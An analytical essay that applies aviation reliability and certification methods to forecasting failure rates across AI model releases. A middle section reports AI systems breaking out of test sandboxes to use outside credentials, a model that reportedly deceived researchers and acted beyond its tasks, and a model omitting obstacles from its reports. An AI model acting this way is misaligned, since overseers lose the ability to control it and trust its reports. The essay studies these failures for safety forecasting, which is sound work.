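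A different way of counting might bring the total slightly closer to the forecast of 52 accidents a year, but the forecast would still be too high. Airbus and Boeing both leave out propeller airliners and most Soviet-built jets, so a count of every kind of airliner would come closer to one accident a week. The two companies also differ on which accidents to count. Each reported six hull losses for 2025, but only five were on both lists. Airbus included an Embraer jet that is too light for Boeing's list, and Boeing included an old 727 cargo aircraft that Airbus did not.

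Weener's method did better than the weekly forecast, which used a constant rate, because he modelled how the rate would change as the fleet changed. But even he only had to allow for new aircraft of a familiar kind.

### Changes that nobody can extrapolate

*Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report that Congress requested from the US National Academies, defines "transformative changes" as changes so novel that their effect on safety can't be extrapolated from current data and methods of analysis. The study committee found gaps in the data and methods for predicting what new hazards such changes might bring. It also found no systematic, well-documented way to work out the risks of new flight rules.

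Electric engines are one example. The FAA's engine standards date from 1965 and assume that engines burn fuel. According to the National Academies, when the manufacturer Safran sought approval for an electric motor for small aircraft, its proposal needed a long list of alternative requirements because high-voltage electronics can fail in ways that fuel-burning engines can't. The accident record of piston and turbine engines is little help in predicting those failures.

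In 2021, another applicant asked the FAA for permission to carry cargo commercially in an aircraft that flew itself, with a supervisor on the ground and a safety pilot on board. The applicant argued that it couldn't afford to gather enough data from non-commercial flights, and that such flights might not represent real operations. The FAA refused in 2022. The National Academies took no position on the merits of the case, but thought it raised the key question of how anyone can collect realistic safety data on a new technology before it is approved to operate. AI developers mostly avoid this problem by releasing the model and learning from its users, which produces data quickly but exposes the users to whatever goes wrong.

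The definition is somewhat circular, since a change counts as transformative if nobody can extrapolate across it, so it doesn't help a forecaster identify such changes in advance. Still, it suggests a useful check, which is to ask of each difference between a new AI model and the old one whether the old data would still apply. The data would probably still apply after a small correction to a filter, but not to the first model that can work unattended for hours. A typical model generation includes changes of both kinds.

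### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Reliability theorists have studied what an assessor can claim about a new system from the record of the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) considered a simpler case than most AI releases, in which new software takes over exactly the same job in the same conditions. An example is a nuclear power station replacing its emergency shutdown system.

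They measure reliability by the probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p be that probability for the old system, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the new system is no worse, its failure probability is at most p. If it is worse, these assumptions don't limit how much worse, so a cautious assessor has to allow for a system that fails every time. The expected failure probability is then at most:

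c × p + (1 − c) × 1

If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor has 90% confidence in the new one, the assessor can't rule out an expected failure rate of 0.1009 for the new system, about a hundred times the old rate.

That worst case is extreme, so here is a milder illustration. Suppose that the old system fails once in 10,000 uses, that the assessor is 90% sure the new one is no worse, and that otherwise it may fail once in 100. The expected failure rate is:

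0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

The new system's expected failure rate is about 0.0011, or eleven times the old rate, and about 92% of it comes from the 10% doubt about the replacement. A better record for the old system would hardly help, because the expected rate for the new one would still be 0.001 even if the old one never failed. Raising confidence in the replacement from 90% to 99% would help much more, reducing the expected rate to about twice the old one.

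Testing the new system can quickly reduce the doubt. A system that fails once in 100 uses has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 uses without a failure. After 500 clean tests, the expected failure rate in the illustration falls to about 0.00011, almost back to the old rate.

But this assumes that a bad replacement would fail once in 100 uses, and in practice nobody would know that. Littlewood and colleagues instead look for the failure rate that would make the forecast worst, given that the system passed its tests. After 500 tests without a failure, that rate is about one failure in 460 uses, which is high enough to do harm but still gives the system a fair chance of passing. The expected failure rate is then about 0.00018. More tests without a failure would bring this down towards the old system's rate but never below it, because an assessor who believes only that the new system is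 "no worse" has to allow that it may be no better.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against applying existing beliefs about the old system to the new one and updating them as test results come in. This is optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one. The beliefs about the old system include some chance that it is very unreliable, and failure-free tests soon rule out a new system that is equally bad. The tests take longer to rule out one that is slightly better, good enough to pass most tests but still not very reliable. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 failure-free tests is 26 failures per million demands, while this method gives fewer than 10.

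All of this requires that the tests be a fair sample of real use, which is doubtful for a model that can distinguish tests from real use. The theory also requires the job to stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, for which engineers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 because they believed conditions on the new rocket would be no harder on it. That belief was wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996. In that case, only the unit's environment was new. With a new AI model, the system and its tasks often both change, because people give a more capable model harder work. A forecaster then needs to be confident that the model is no worse and that its new tasks are no more demanding.

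In practice, it is hard to know what value to give c. Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case in which anyone has estimated it, and they call the values in their own examples arbitrary. For software that programmers have changed only to fix bugs, they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since such fixes more often improve a program than make it worse. For AI models, one could start with how often a new release has done worse than the last on the same safety test.

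### Safety measures across AI releases

Developers don't always publish results from the same tests for consecutive models, but some comparisons are available from 2025 and 2026. Some results improved from one model to the next, and others got worse.

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), the safety report that accompanied the models' release, found that o3 made up facts on 33% of questions in a test about people, up from 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 was deceptive in 2.1% of its responses that used reasoning, down from 4.8% for o3. These are different tests, so the results don't form a trend, but o3 did worse than o1 on the first and GPT-5 did better than o3 on the second.

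The largest change in 2026 was in Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers put each model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and measured the share of scenarios in which it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox. That share fell from 39% for Mythos 5, released in June, to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

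That is very good news if it holds up outside the test, but anyone who had used the old figure of 39% as a forecast would have been wrong by a factor of more than 12. Two figures are too few to establish a trend, so it's hard to say whether the next model will score 0.3% or 30%. One reason for optimism is that Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 3.3%. Anthropic may have found a method that works on several models, in which case the improvement could last as long as the company keeps using it.

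Mythos 5.1, released between those two Mythos models, did not show the same clear progress on other measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about how its models behave. So a company's estimate of risk can rise between releases even when the new model hasn't clearly done worse on its tests.

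It also isn't always clear whether a failure rate describes a model or a product built on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In those areas, Mythos's failure rate could be a poor guide to Fable's, even though the two came out on the same day.

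OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a replacement that people wrongly expected to be better. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its replacement in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

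This raises the same problem as the aviation forecasts. OpenAI acted on a warning, so nobody will find out how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed in public use. A list of released models also makes progress look smoother than it was. A forecaster who compares GPT-6 Astra with its released successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, misses the bad result in between, which is evidence about how reliably OpenAI's training produces safe models.

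GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

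Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is safer than GPT-6 Astra depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of failure, because there is no agreed way to add AI failures into one total. In aviation, automation prevented some accidents and caused others, but forecasters could count hull losses and see whether the total had fallen.

These comparisons are too few to estimate c, and they aren't a fair sample, since developers choose which results to publish and journalists prefer dramatic ones. Even so, 90% confidence that the next model will be no worse on any given measure would be hard to defend. At 60% confidence, the expected failure rate in the earlier illustration would be about 40 times the old rate.

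The types of failure do seem to carry over. For instance, models from both companies have gone beyond their assigned tasks, and deception has been a concern in several OpenAI models. The record of one generation is therefore a decent guide to which failures testers should look for in the next, though a poor one to how often they will find them.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A developer could largely answer this question by running a fixed set of tests on every model it trains, including those it decides not to release, and publishing all the results. Before each round of tests, one group of forecasters would predict the new model's failure rates with access to its predecessors' results, and another group would predict them without that access. If the first group did clearly better over many models, the record of one generation would help predict the next. If it did no better,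 forecasters should treat each model as a new system.

The published results would also give a value for c, though slowly. Suppose every release has the same chance of being no worse than the last on some measure. It would take 29 releases in a row that were no worse to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that this chance is at least 90%. If one release were worse, it would take 46. With a new model every two months, 29 releases would take almost five years, and by then the developer would probably have changed its training methods so much that the early results no longer applied.

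A tested theory could provide an answer sooner. Aviation has had only four generations of jet airliner, but engineers can calculate much of what a new wing will do before anyone flies it. The equivalent for AI would be researchers who could predict how much a planned change in training would move a given failure rate. They would need to be right several times in a row, about failures as well as successes. For example, they would need to predict the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI had trained it.

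## Is there time, and are there enough data, to learn before the next release?

If forecasters have to treat each AI model as a new system, they have only until the next release to learn its failure rate from its own tests and use. That is weeks or months, compared with years in aviation, but in that time a popular model gets far more use than all the world's airliners. The extra use makes up for the shorter time when failures are common and easy to notice, but mostly not when they are rare and severe.

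### Certification times and release intervals

The Boeing 777-9 shows how slow aviation can be. It is a larger version of an airliner that has carried passengers since 1995. Boeing applied for its approval on December 6, 2013, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2019). Thirteen years later, the FAA still hasn't certified it. Boeing (2025) moved the expected first delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. In October 2026 the company was still flying certification tests and still planned to make the first delivery in 2027, according to Airways' *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*. Aviation Week's podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* predicts another delay.

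The FAA's document shows where some of the time goes. On the 777-9, as on earlier 777s, the pilot's controls have no direct link to the surfaces that steer the aircraft, so the pilot can't feel how far those surfaces have moved. In unusual conditions, a surface could be close to its limit without the crew knowing, and they might lose control. Existing standards didn't cover this. In May 2019, more than five years after Boeing applied, the FAA proposed requiring the aircraft to alert the crew, and gave the public 45 days to comment. The engines have had problems too. In September 2026, GE Aerospace's finance chief said he was confident that a durability problem with an engine seal would not delay the aircraft, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*.

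Even a new size of an approved aircraft can take years to certify. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, but BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) reports that the FAA certified its smallest version, the MAX 7, only in the third quarter of 2026 and its largest, the MAX 10, in October. Airlines will not get their first MAX 10s until 2027, according to *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026). These are slow cases, as the usual time in the early 1990s was four to five years from a programme's go-ahead, and the FAA has examined Boeing's designs more closely since the two MAX crashes.

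The leading AI developers worked much faster in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released three Mythos models between June and November, or one about every two and a half months. Google was faster still, releasing its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But developers often sell several models side by side, so four releases may not be four model generations.

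A developer with a new model every two months would have released 78 in the time Boeing has spent waiting for the 777-9.

Not all of those thirteen years produced evidence about how often the 777-9 will fail, since some of the time probably went on redesign and paperwork. But the earlier 777s kept flying throughout, so forecasters could keep learning from them. When an AI developer replaces a model after two months and moves its users to the new one, the old model's record mostly stops growing.

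### How long investigations take

Under international rules, accident investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if they can, but many of the investigations that Ryan counted still don't have one. If a developer released a new AI model every two months, it would release six more during a 12-month investigation.

The 737 MAX crashes show that a second accident can happen before investigators finish explaining the first. The first crash was in October 2018, and nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond if the aircraft's nose kept pitching down. The second crash came in March 2019, a little over four months after the first. Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first crash in October 2019. Regulators had acted quickly but with an incomplete understanding of the fault, much as the Comet's engineers had in 1954.

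AI investigations could be much quicker than air crash investigations. A developer with a log of the conversation can run the same request thousands of times, then change one word and run it again, whereas crash investigators can't rerun the accident with one thing changed. These tests will often show what triggers a failure. Finding out why the trigger has that effect is harder, and the developer may replace the model before anyone succeeds.

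Findings can still be useful after the next release, because kinds of failure often carry over from one model to the next. If investigators find that a model deleted files because it misread an ambiguous instruction, testers can look for the same mistake in its successor, though they will have to measure again how often it occurs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has been used n times without a failure. Dividing failures by uses gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which is too optimistic if n is small. A more cautious approach is to find the highest failure rate at which n uses without a failure would still be plausible.

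If each use fails with probability p, and the uses are independent of each other, then the chance of no failures in n uses is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability p on each use, its chance of getting through n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli used this standard formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to work out what tests can establish about flight software. If p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, after 300 uses without a failure, the bound is about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

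To show that a kind of accident happens less than once in 10 million flights, a forecaster needs 30 million flights without one. Airbus counted 35.2 million flights in 2025, so this would take about ten months of world traffic.

For the most dangerous failures, engineers often use a much stricter target of one failure per billion flight hours. Showing that a rate is below this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. The world's airliners fly about 70 million hours a year, assuming an average flight lasts two hours, so they would take about 43 years to fly that many.

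No single aircraft type flies nearly that much. The 737 MAX has made about 7.4 million departures in nine years. Even if it had never crashed, we could conclude from the rule only that it crashes less than once in about 2.5 million flights.

The rule works best for a technology that stays in service for decades. Generation 4 airliners, for example, have made more than 293 million flights and have had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the last ten years. If half of those flights took place in that period, the rate of such accidents is probably below one in 49 million flights. This estimate is slightly optimistic, since the period is of interest partly because it had no such accidents.

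### Why tests before service can't establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a manufacturer would need to collect this evidence before anyone boards the aircraft. A computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed.

Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten. Even after the first failure, they wouldn't have enough data to estimate the failure rate well.

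Engineers fix a system when it fails and test it again, so they might hope to predict its eventual reliability from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. If progress continued along the same curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

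*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. The system's average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so fixing each later one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

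They also worked out what someone with no other information should expect from a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing. Its chance of running for a further time t is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without one. People can be more confident if they have other good evidence, such as a simple design that closely follows a proven one. But most of their confidence then comes from that evidence, and the test adds little.

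A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company whose first n products all met their reliability target. With no other information, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, so the chance that the sixth product will miss the target is about 14%. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters.

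Airliners fly safely, though testing their software could not have proved beforehand that they would. Regulators approve the software because it has been carefully designed and checked, and years of service then show whether they were right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that there is still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve reliability. Aviation's advantage over AI is therefore mostly in what happens after approval. A new type of aircraft enters service a few at a time and stays in use for decades, which gives people time to find what the tests missed.

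AI developers can test much faster than aircraft manufacturers. Butler and Finelli made one exception to their conclusion, for a system that rarely needs to act but that engineers can test quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. A developer can similarly run millions of prompts across many copies of a model at once. But someone has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the test. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that marks the results.

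Even a large test covers far fewer prompts than a model receives after release. If a model passes 100,000 realistic tests without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 33,000. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that could still mean up to about 75,000 failures a day.

### The same calculation for an AI assistant

OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. The number is probably higher now. The table compares the July figure with the flights that Airbus counted in 2025.

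| To show that the failure rate is below | Uses needed without a failure | World airliner traffic | ChatGPT at 2.5 billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 month | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 months | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 85 years | 29 hours |

Heavy use lets an AI developer measure the rate of a common failure, such as a made-up reference, more precisely in a day than an airline could measure any failure rate in a year, provided the developer has a way to recognize the failure. It also exposes rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of running on one computer would appear about every two days across a million computers. LeCun's hope that developers will refine AI in service is most plausible for failures like these, since a developer may be able to fix one within a week of finding it.

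But a low failure rate is less reassuring when use is so heavy. A rate of one in 10 million would be excellent for fatal accidents in aviation. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, it means 250 daily failures, which would matter little if they were bad recipes but would be intolerable if they were successful cyberattacks.

For severe failures, people mostly want to know how many to expect before the next model arrives, and here the advantage of having so many prompts disappears. Suppose a model handles 150 billion prompts in two months without a catastrophe. The rule of three then puts the rate below one in 50 billion. But if the model handles another 150 billion prompts in the next two months, up to three catastrophes would still be consistent with that bound. The same would be true of a model that handled a thousand prompts in each period. The forecast depends on how long the past record is relative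 to the period being forecast, and a model that its developer replaces every two months never has a long record.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a similar answer. Without other information, two months without a catastrophe imply only an even chance of another two. Most people would put the chance of a catastrophe in the next two months well below half, and they may be right, but they must be relying on something besides the first two months.

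The table is also based on three assumptions that are false for AI: that every failure is detected, that each prompt is an independent test, and that next month's prompts will resemble this month's.

People notice when an airliner crashes, but they may not notice when a model gives a wrong dose or writes code with a security flaw that an attacker finds a year later. If people detect one failure in 1,000, then 3 billion prompts without a detected failure show only that the true failure rate is below about one per million prompts. This correction requires knowing the share of failures that people detect, and the developer may not have even a rough estimate of it.

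Prompts also resemble one another. Thousands of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send the same instructions with every request. If the 3 billion prompts consist of groups of 1,000 near-copies that all succeed or fail together, they count as only 3 million independent tests. Running the same prompt again would show whether the model's answer varies, but not how it handles prompts that nobody has tried.

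The mix of uses changes too. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that reliability belongs to a system in a particular environment, and said that nobody could reliably predict failures in one environment from those in another. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 starts a long job that the model does unattended, and that 3 billion prompts pass without a failure. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then one in a billion. But only 3 million of those prompts started unattended jobs, so the bound for those jobs is one in a million. If such jobs grow to a tenth of all prompts, the bound on the overall rate becomes about one in 10 million, which is a hundred times weaker, even though the model hasn't changed.

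The worst harms may require a rare combination of circumstances. For example, a model might help someone make a weapon only if that person already has the right training and equipment and asks in a way that gets past the safeguards. Developers can learn almost nothing about that case from billions of requests for help with emails. Testers can and should simulate it, but they then learn how the model responds to an attack rather than how often such attacks will happen.

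Other harms take time to appear. The Comet's cabin cracked after about 1,000 flights. If de Havilland had built 1,000 Comets and flown each one once, it would have had 1,000 safe flights and no sign of metal fatigue. Some harms from AI may build up in a similar way. For instance, doctors who rely on a model for years may become worse at spotting its mistakes, and having a billion users in the first month would not reveal that any sooner.

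### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one fault makes many copies of a system, or several of its parts, fail together. Airliners are vulnerable to this too. Both MAX crashes involved the same software, which was installed across the fleet. But many aviation failures are local. A worn tyre or a tired pilot endangers only one aircraft.

When one hosted model serves everyone, nearly anything that goes wrong with it affects all its users. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use different software to check prescriptions, and that each program has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one hospital a year has a fault. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, with the same chance of a fault, the average is still one hospital a year, but about once in 1,000 years, all 1,000 have a fault at the same time.

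The second arrangement is much harder to learn about. Ten years without a fault in the separate programs amount to 10,000 independent trials and put the yearly chance of a fault below about 0.03%. Ten years without a fault in the shared model amount to only ten trials, which are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 26%. The hospitals may have checked the same number of prescriptions in both cases, so a forecaster who counted hospitals or prescriptions would be far too confident about the shared model. The hospitals will not use any current model for ten years, so each model will provide fewer than ten trials.

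Simultaneous failures are also harder to cope with. If one hospital's software fails, neighbouring hospitals can take some of its patients, but they can't if their software fails at the same time.

Using several models from different developers should help, though probably less than people would expect. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using separately built versions of a program brings some gain in reliability over a single version. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 uses, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million uses. In practice they fail together more often, because some inputs are hard for any program. When one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. AI models from different companies may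 have even more in common, since developers train them in similar ways on much of the same public text.

### Grounding aircraft and withdrawing models

If a fault appears, a regulator can ground the aircraft. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash and kept it on the ground for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and the FAA reviewed the design. Airlines lost a lot of money, but most passengers could fly on something else. The FAA was slow, however, to decide that the aircraft had a dangerous fault, and had let it fly for more than four months after the first crash.

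A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than anyone can ground a fleet. Because the model runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can stop all use within minutes, or switch everyone back to the previous version. This is an excellent safeguard if the old model is still available and has a good record, and aviation has no close equivalent.

A developer could hesitate to withdraw a model suddenly, though, because doing so may cause failures of its own. Other companies build products on the model and may have adjusted them to its behavior, and an agent that loses its model halfway through a job could leave a database half changed. Withdrawal also can't undo what the model has already done. Faulty code stays in people's products until someone finds and replaces it.

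Fast withdrawal helps only once someone has noticed the fault. If a fault affects one prompt in a million, a model that receives 2.5 billion prompts a day will fail 2,500 times a day. If the developer takes three weeks to notice the fault and another hour to withdraw the model, there will be about 52,000 failures, nearly all before anyone noticed. Withdrawing the model in a minute instead of an hour would prevent only about 100 of them, while noticing the fault in one week instead of three would prevent about 35,000.

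Some developers release models that people can download and run on their own computers, and nobody can recall these. The developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, and websites can stop offering the old one, but existing copies keep working. Their owners may never hear of the problem, or may prefer the faulty version. Some owners will have removed the safeguards on purpose.

A regulator can ground an aircraft even after its manufacturer has sold it. An airliner has a registration number and needs airports, spare parts and licensed mechanics, so an airline can't easily keep flying it in secret. But a downloaded model needs only a suitable computer, so a forecaster can't assume that harm from a faulty model will stop when its developer withdraws it. The forecast should count the remaining copies for as long as people are likely to use them.

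Downloadable models have one advantage for forecasting, because a copy that nobody alters stays the same for years and could build up the long record that hosted models lack. But no one knows how many copies are in use or how many prompts they handle, and a count of failures can't give a failure rate without those numbers.

### Measuring how long failures take to appear

Developers could find out whether there is enough time by publishing the dates when each model was released and replaced and, for each kind of serious failure, the dates when the first known case occurred and when someone recognized the problem. If people recognized nearly all of these kinds of failure before the successor arrived, a few months of heavy use would be enough to learn about them. If they recognized many only later, developers would be releasing each new model before anyone understood the serious failures of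 the previous one.

These dates would leave out failures that nobody noticed. To estimate how many there are, a developer could mix known failures into the records that its reviewers and monitoring software check. If the reviewers and software caught 50 of 1,000, they would probably be missing about 95% of real failures of that kind, and forecasters could adjust their estimate of the failure rate upward. The planted failures would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange for the subtle failures that matter most.

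A developer could also keep some models unchanged for a year or more for a small group of users who agreed to stay on them. Forecasters would use the first two months of data to predict how many failures of each kind would occur in the next ten months, adjusting for changes in what people ask for. If the forecasts were usually right, a short record would be enough to predict those kinds of failure. A steady, unpredicted rise would suggest harms that build up over time. But a small group would probably not include the rare users and circumstances behind the worst failures, so the developer would also have to track what happened to the work the main group did with earlier models.

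## Can the hazards of a general-purpose system be listed in advance?

Counting failures after release reveals little about the rarest and worst ones, so aviation also relies on hazard analysis, which starts from a system's design. Hazard analysis is attractive for new AI models because it doesn't require an accident record, but it requires a list of the system's functions, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

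### From a list of functions to a probability

The US rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can comply with it. Engineers start by listing the functions of the whole aircraft and of each system. They then ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and which functions could fail together. The list for the whole aircraft doesn't depend on how engineers build the parts, because every airliner has to climb, turn, slow down and keep its cabin pressurized, whether cables or computers move the controls.

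Engineers then classify each failure by its effects, and the class determines how often the FAA will let it happen.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
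| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A failure's class can depend on when it happens. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* includes a sample entry that classes brakes failing without warning on landing as catastrophic, because the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed. The same failure during taxiing has a separate entry, because the aircraft would hit something at low speed. A flight has only a few phases, so engineers can consider each failure in all of them.

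### Loss of pitch control

The last step is to show that the design meets its targets. For example, pilots control an aircraft's pitch, raising or lowering its nose, mainly with the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail. The elevators might stop responding or move without a command. If the pilots lose all control of pitch, they probably can't land safely, so this failure is catastrophic and must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The rule, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

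The aircraft therefore needs a backup. Suppose its main control computer fails once in a million flight hours, and a standby then takes over. The standby might already have failed without anyone noticing. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, the probability of losing both in a given hour is:

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

This just meets the target, provided the chance that the standby has already failed stays at 1 in 1,000. If the standby fails once in 100,000 hours, mechanics have to check it every 100 hours, and the manufacturer must make that check a condition of the aircraft's approval. The FAA accepts an arrangement like this only if it is impractical to add more protection, such as a monitor that reports the standby's failure immediately.

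Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two computers with the same software bug could fail together, so the FAA would count that as a single failure. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 burst, and debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's controls. More than 100 of the 296 people on board died. If each system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a trillion hours.

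Engineers can also list the right hazard and misjudge its severity. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX considered the possibility that its new software would push the nose down by mistake, as it did in both crashes. Boeing rated this hazard "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the software. Congress later told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so. But the FAA still doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake.

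### The origin of one in a billion

The target comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do no worse, which allowed one catastrophe per 10 million hours from all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check this would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

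1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

These were rough assumptions, and the FAA says that the resulting limit isn't a goal for the accident rate. At about 70 million flight hours a year, 100 hazards each occurring at exactly the limit would destroy seven airliners a year. Airbus counted six hull losses from all causes in 2025, so real systems must be doing better than the limit. The FAA has kept the limit because the method as a whole has worked well in service. It also won't accept a calculation that meets the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen.

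For AI, the most important part of this calculation is the division by 100. It turns a limit on total risk into a limit on each hazard, which works only if someone knows roughly how many hazards there are. With 1,000 hazards, each at the limit, aircraft systems alone would cause one catastrophe per million flight hours, the same rate the regulators had started with for all causes combined.

### Why a trained network can't be traced to its requirements

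Since tests can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators look at how engineers developed the software. The main standard is DO-178C (2011), and its requirements are strictest for software that could cause a catastrophe. According to Zietsman, engineers of such software must connect four levels of description: what the system must do, what the software must do, how the software will do it, and the code.

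For example, the FAA now requires that the system on new designs alert the crew when an elevator is close to its limit. A software requirement might be to issue the alert once the elevator has been past 95% of its travel for half a second. A more detailed requirement might be that the program reads the position sensor 50 times a second. Engineers then write the code, along with tests to show that the code meets each requirement.

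They also have to trace backward, from any line of code to the requirement it serves. Certifiers will object to a line that serves none, even if it works perfectly, because the software might do something that nobody asked for or assessed for hazards. But tracing doesn't show whether a requirement was wise. The 737 MAX's software did what its designers intended when it received a false reading.

Engineers can trace the program that runs a neural network, since it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But the network's behavior comes from its parameters, which training adjusts together. If a certifier asks why one parameter is 0.02 and not 0.03, the only answer may be that the whole set scored well with that value. Changing it might slightly alter thousands of answers. An unwanted ability would not appear as a stray line of code that engineers could find and delete.

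### Applying the method to a general-purpose model

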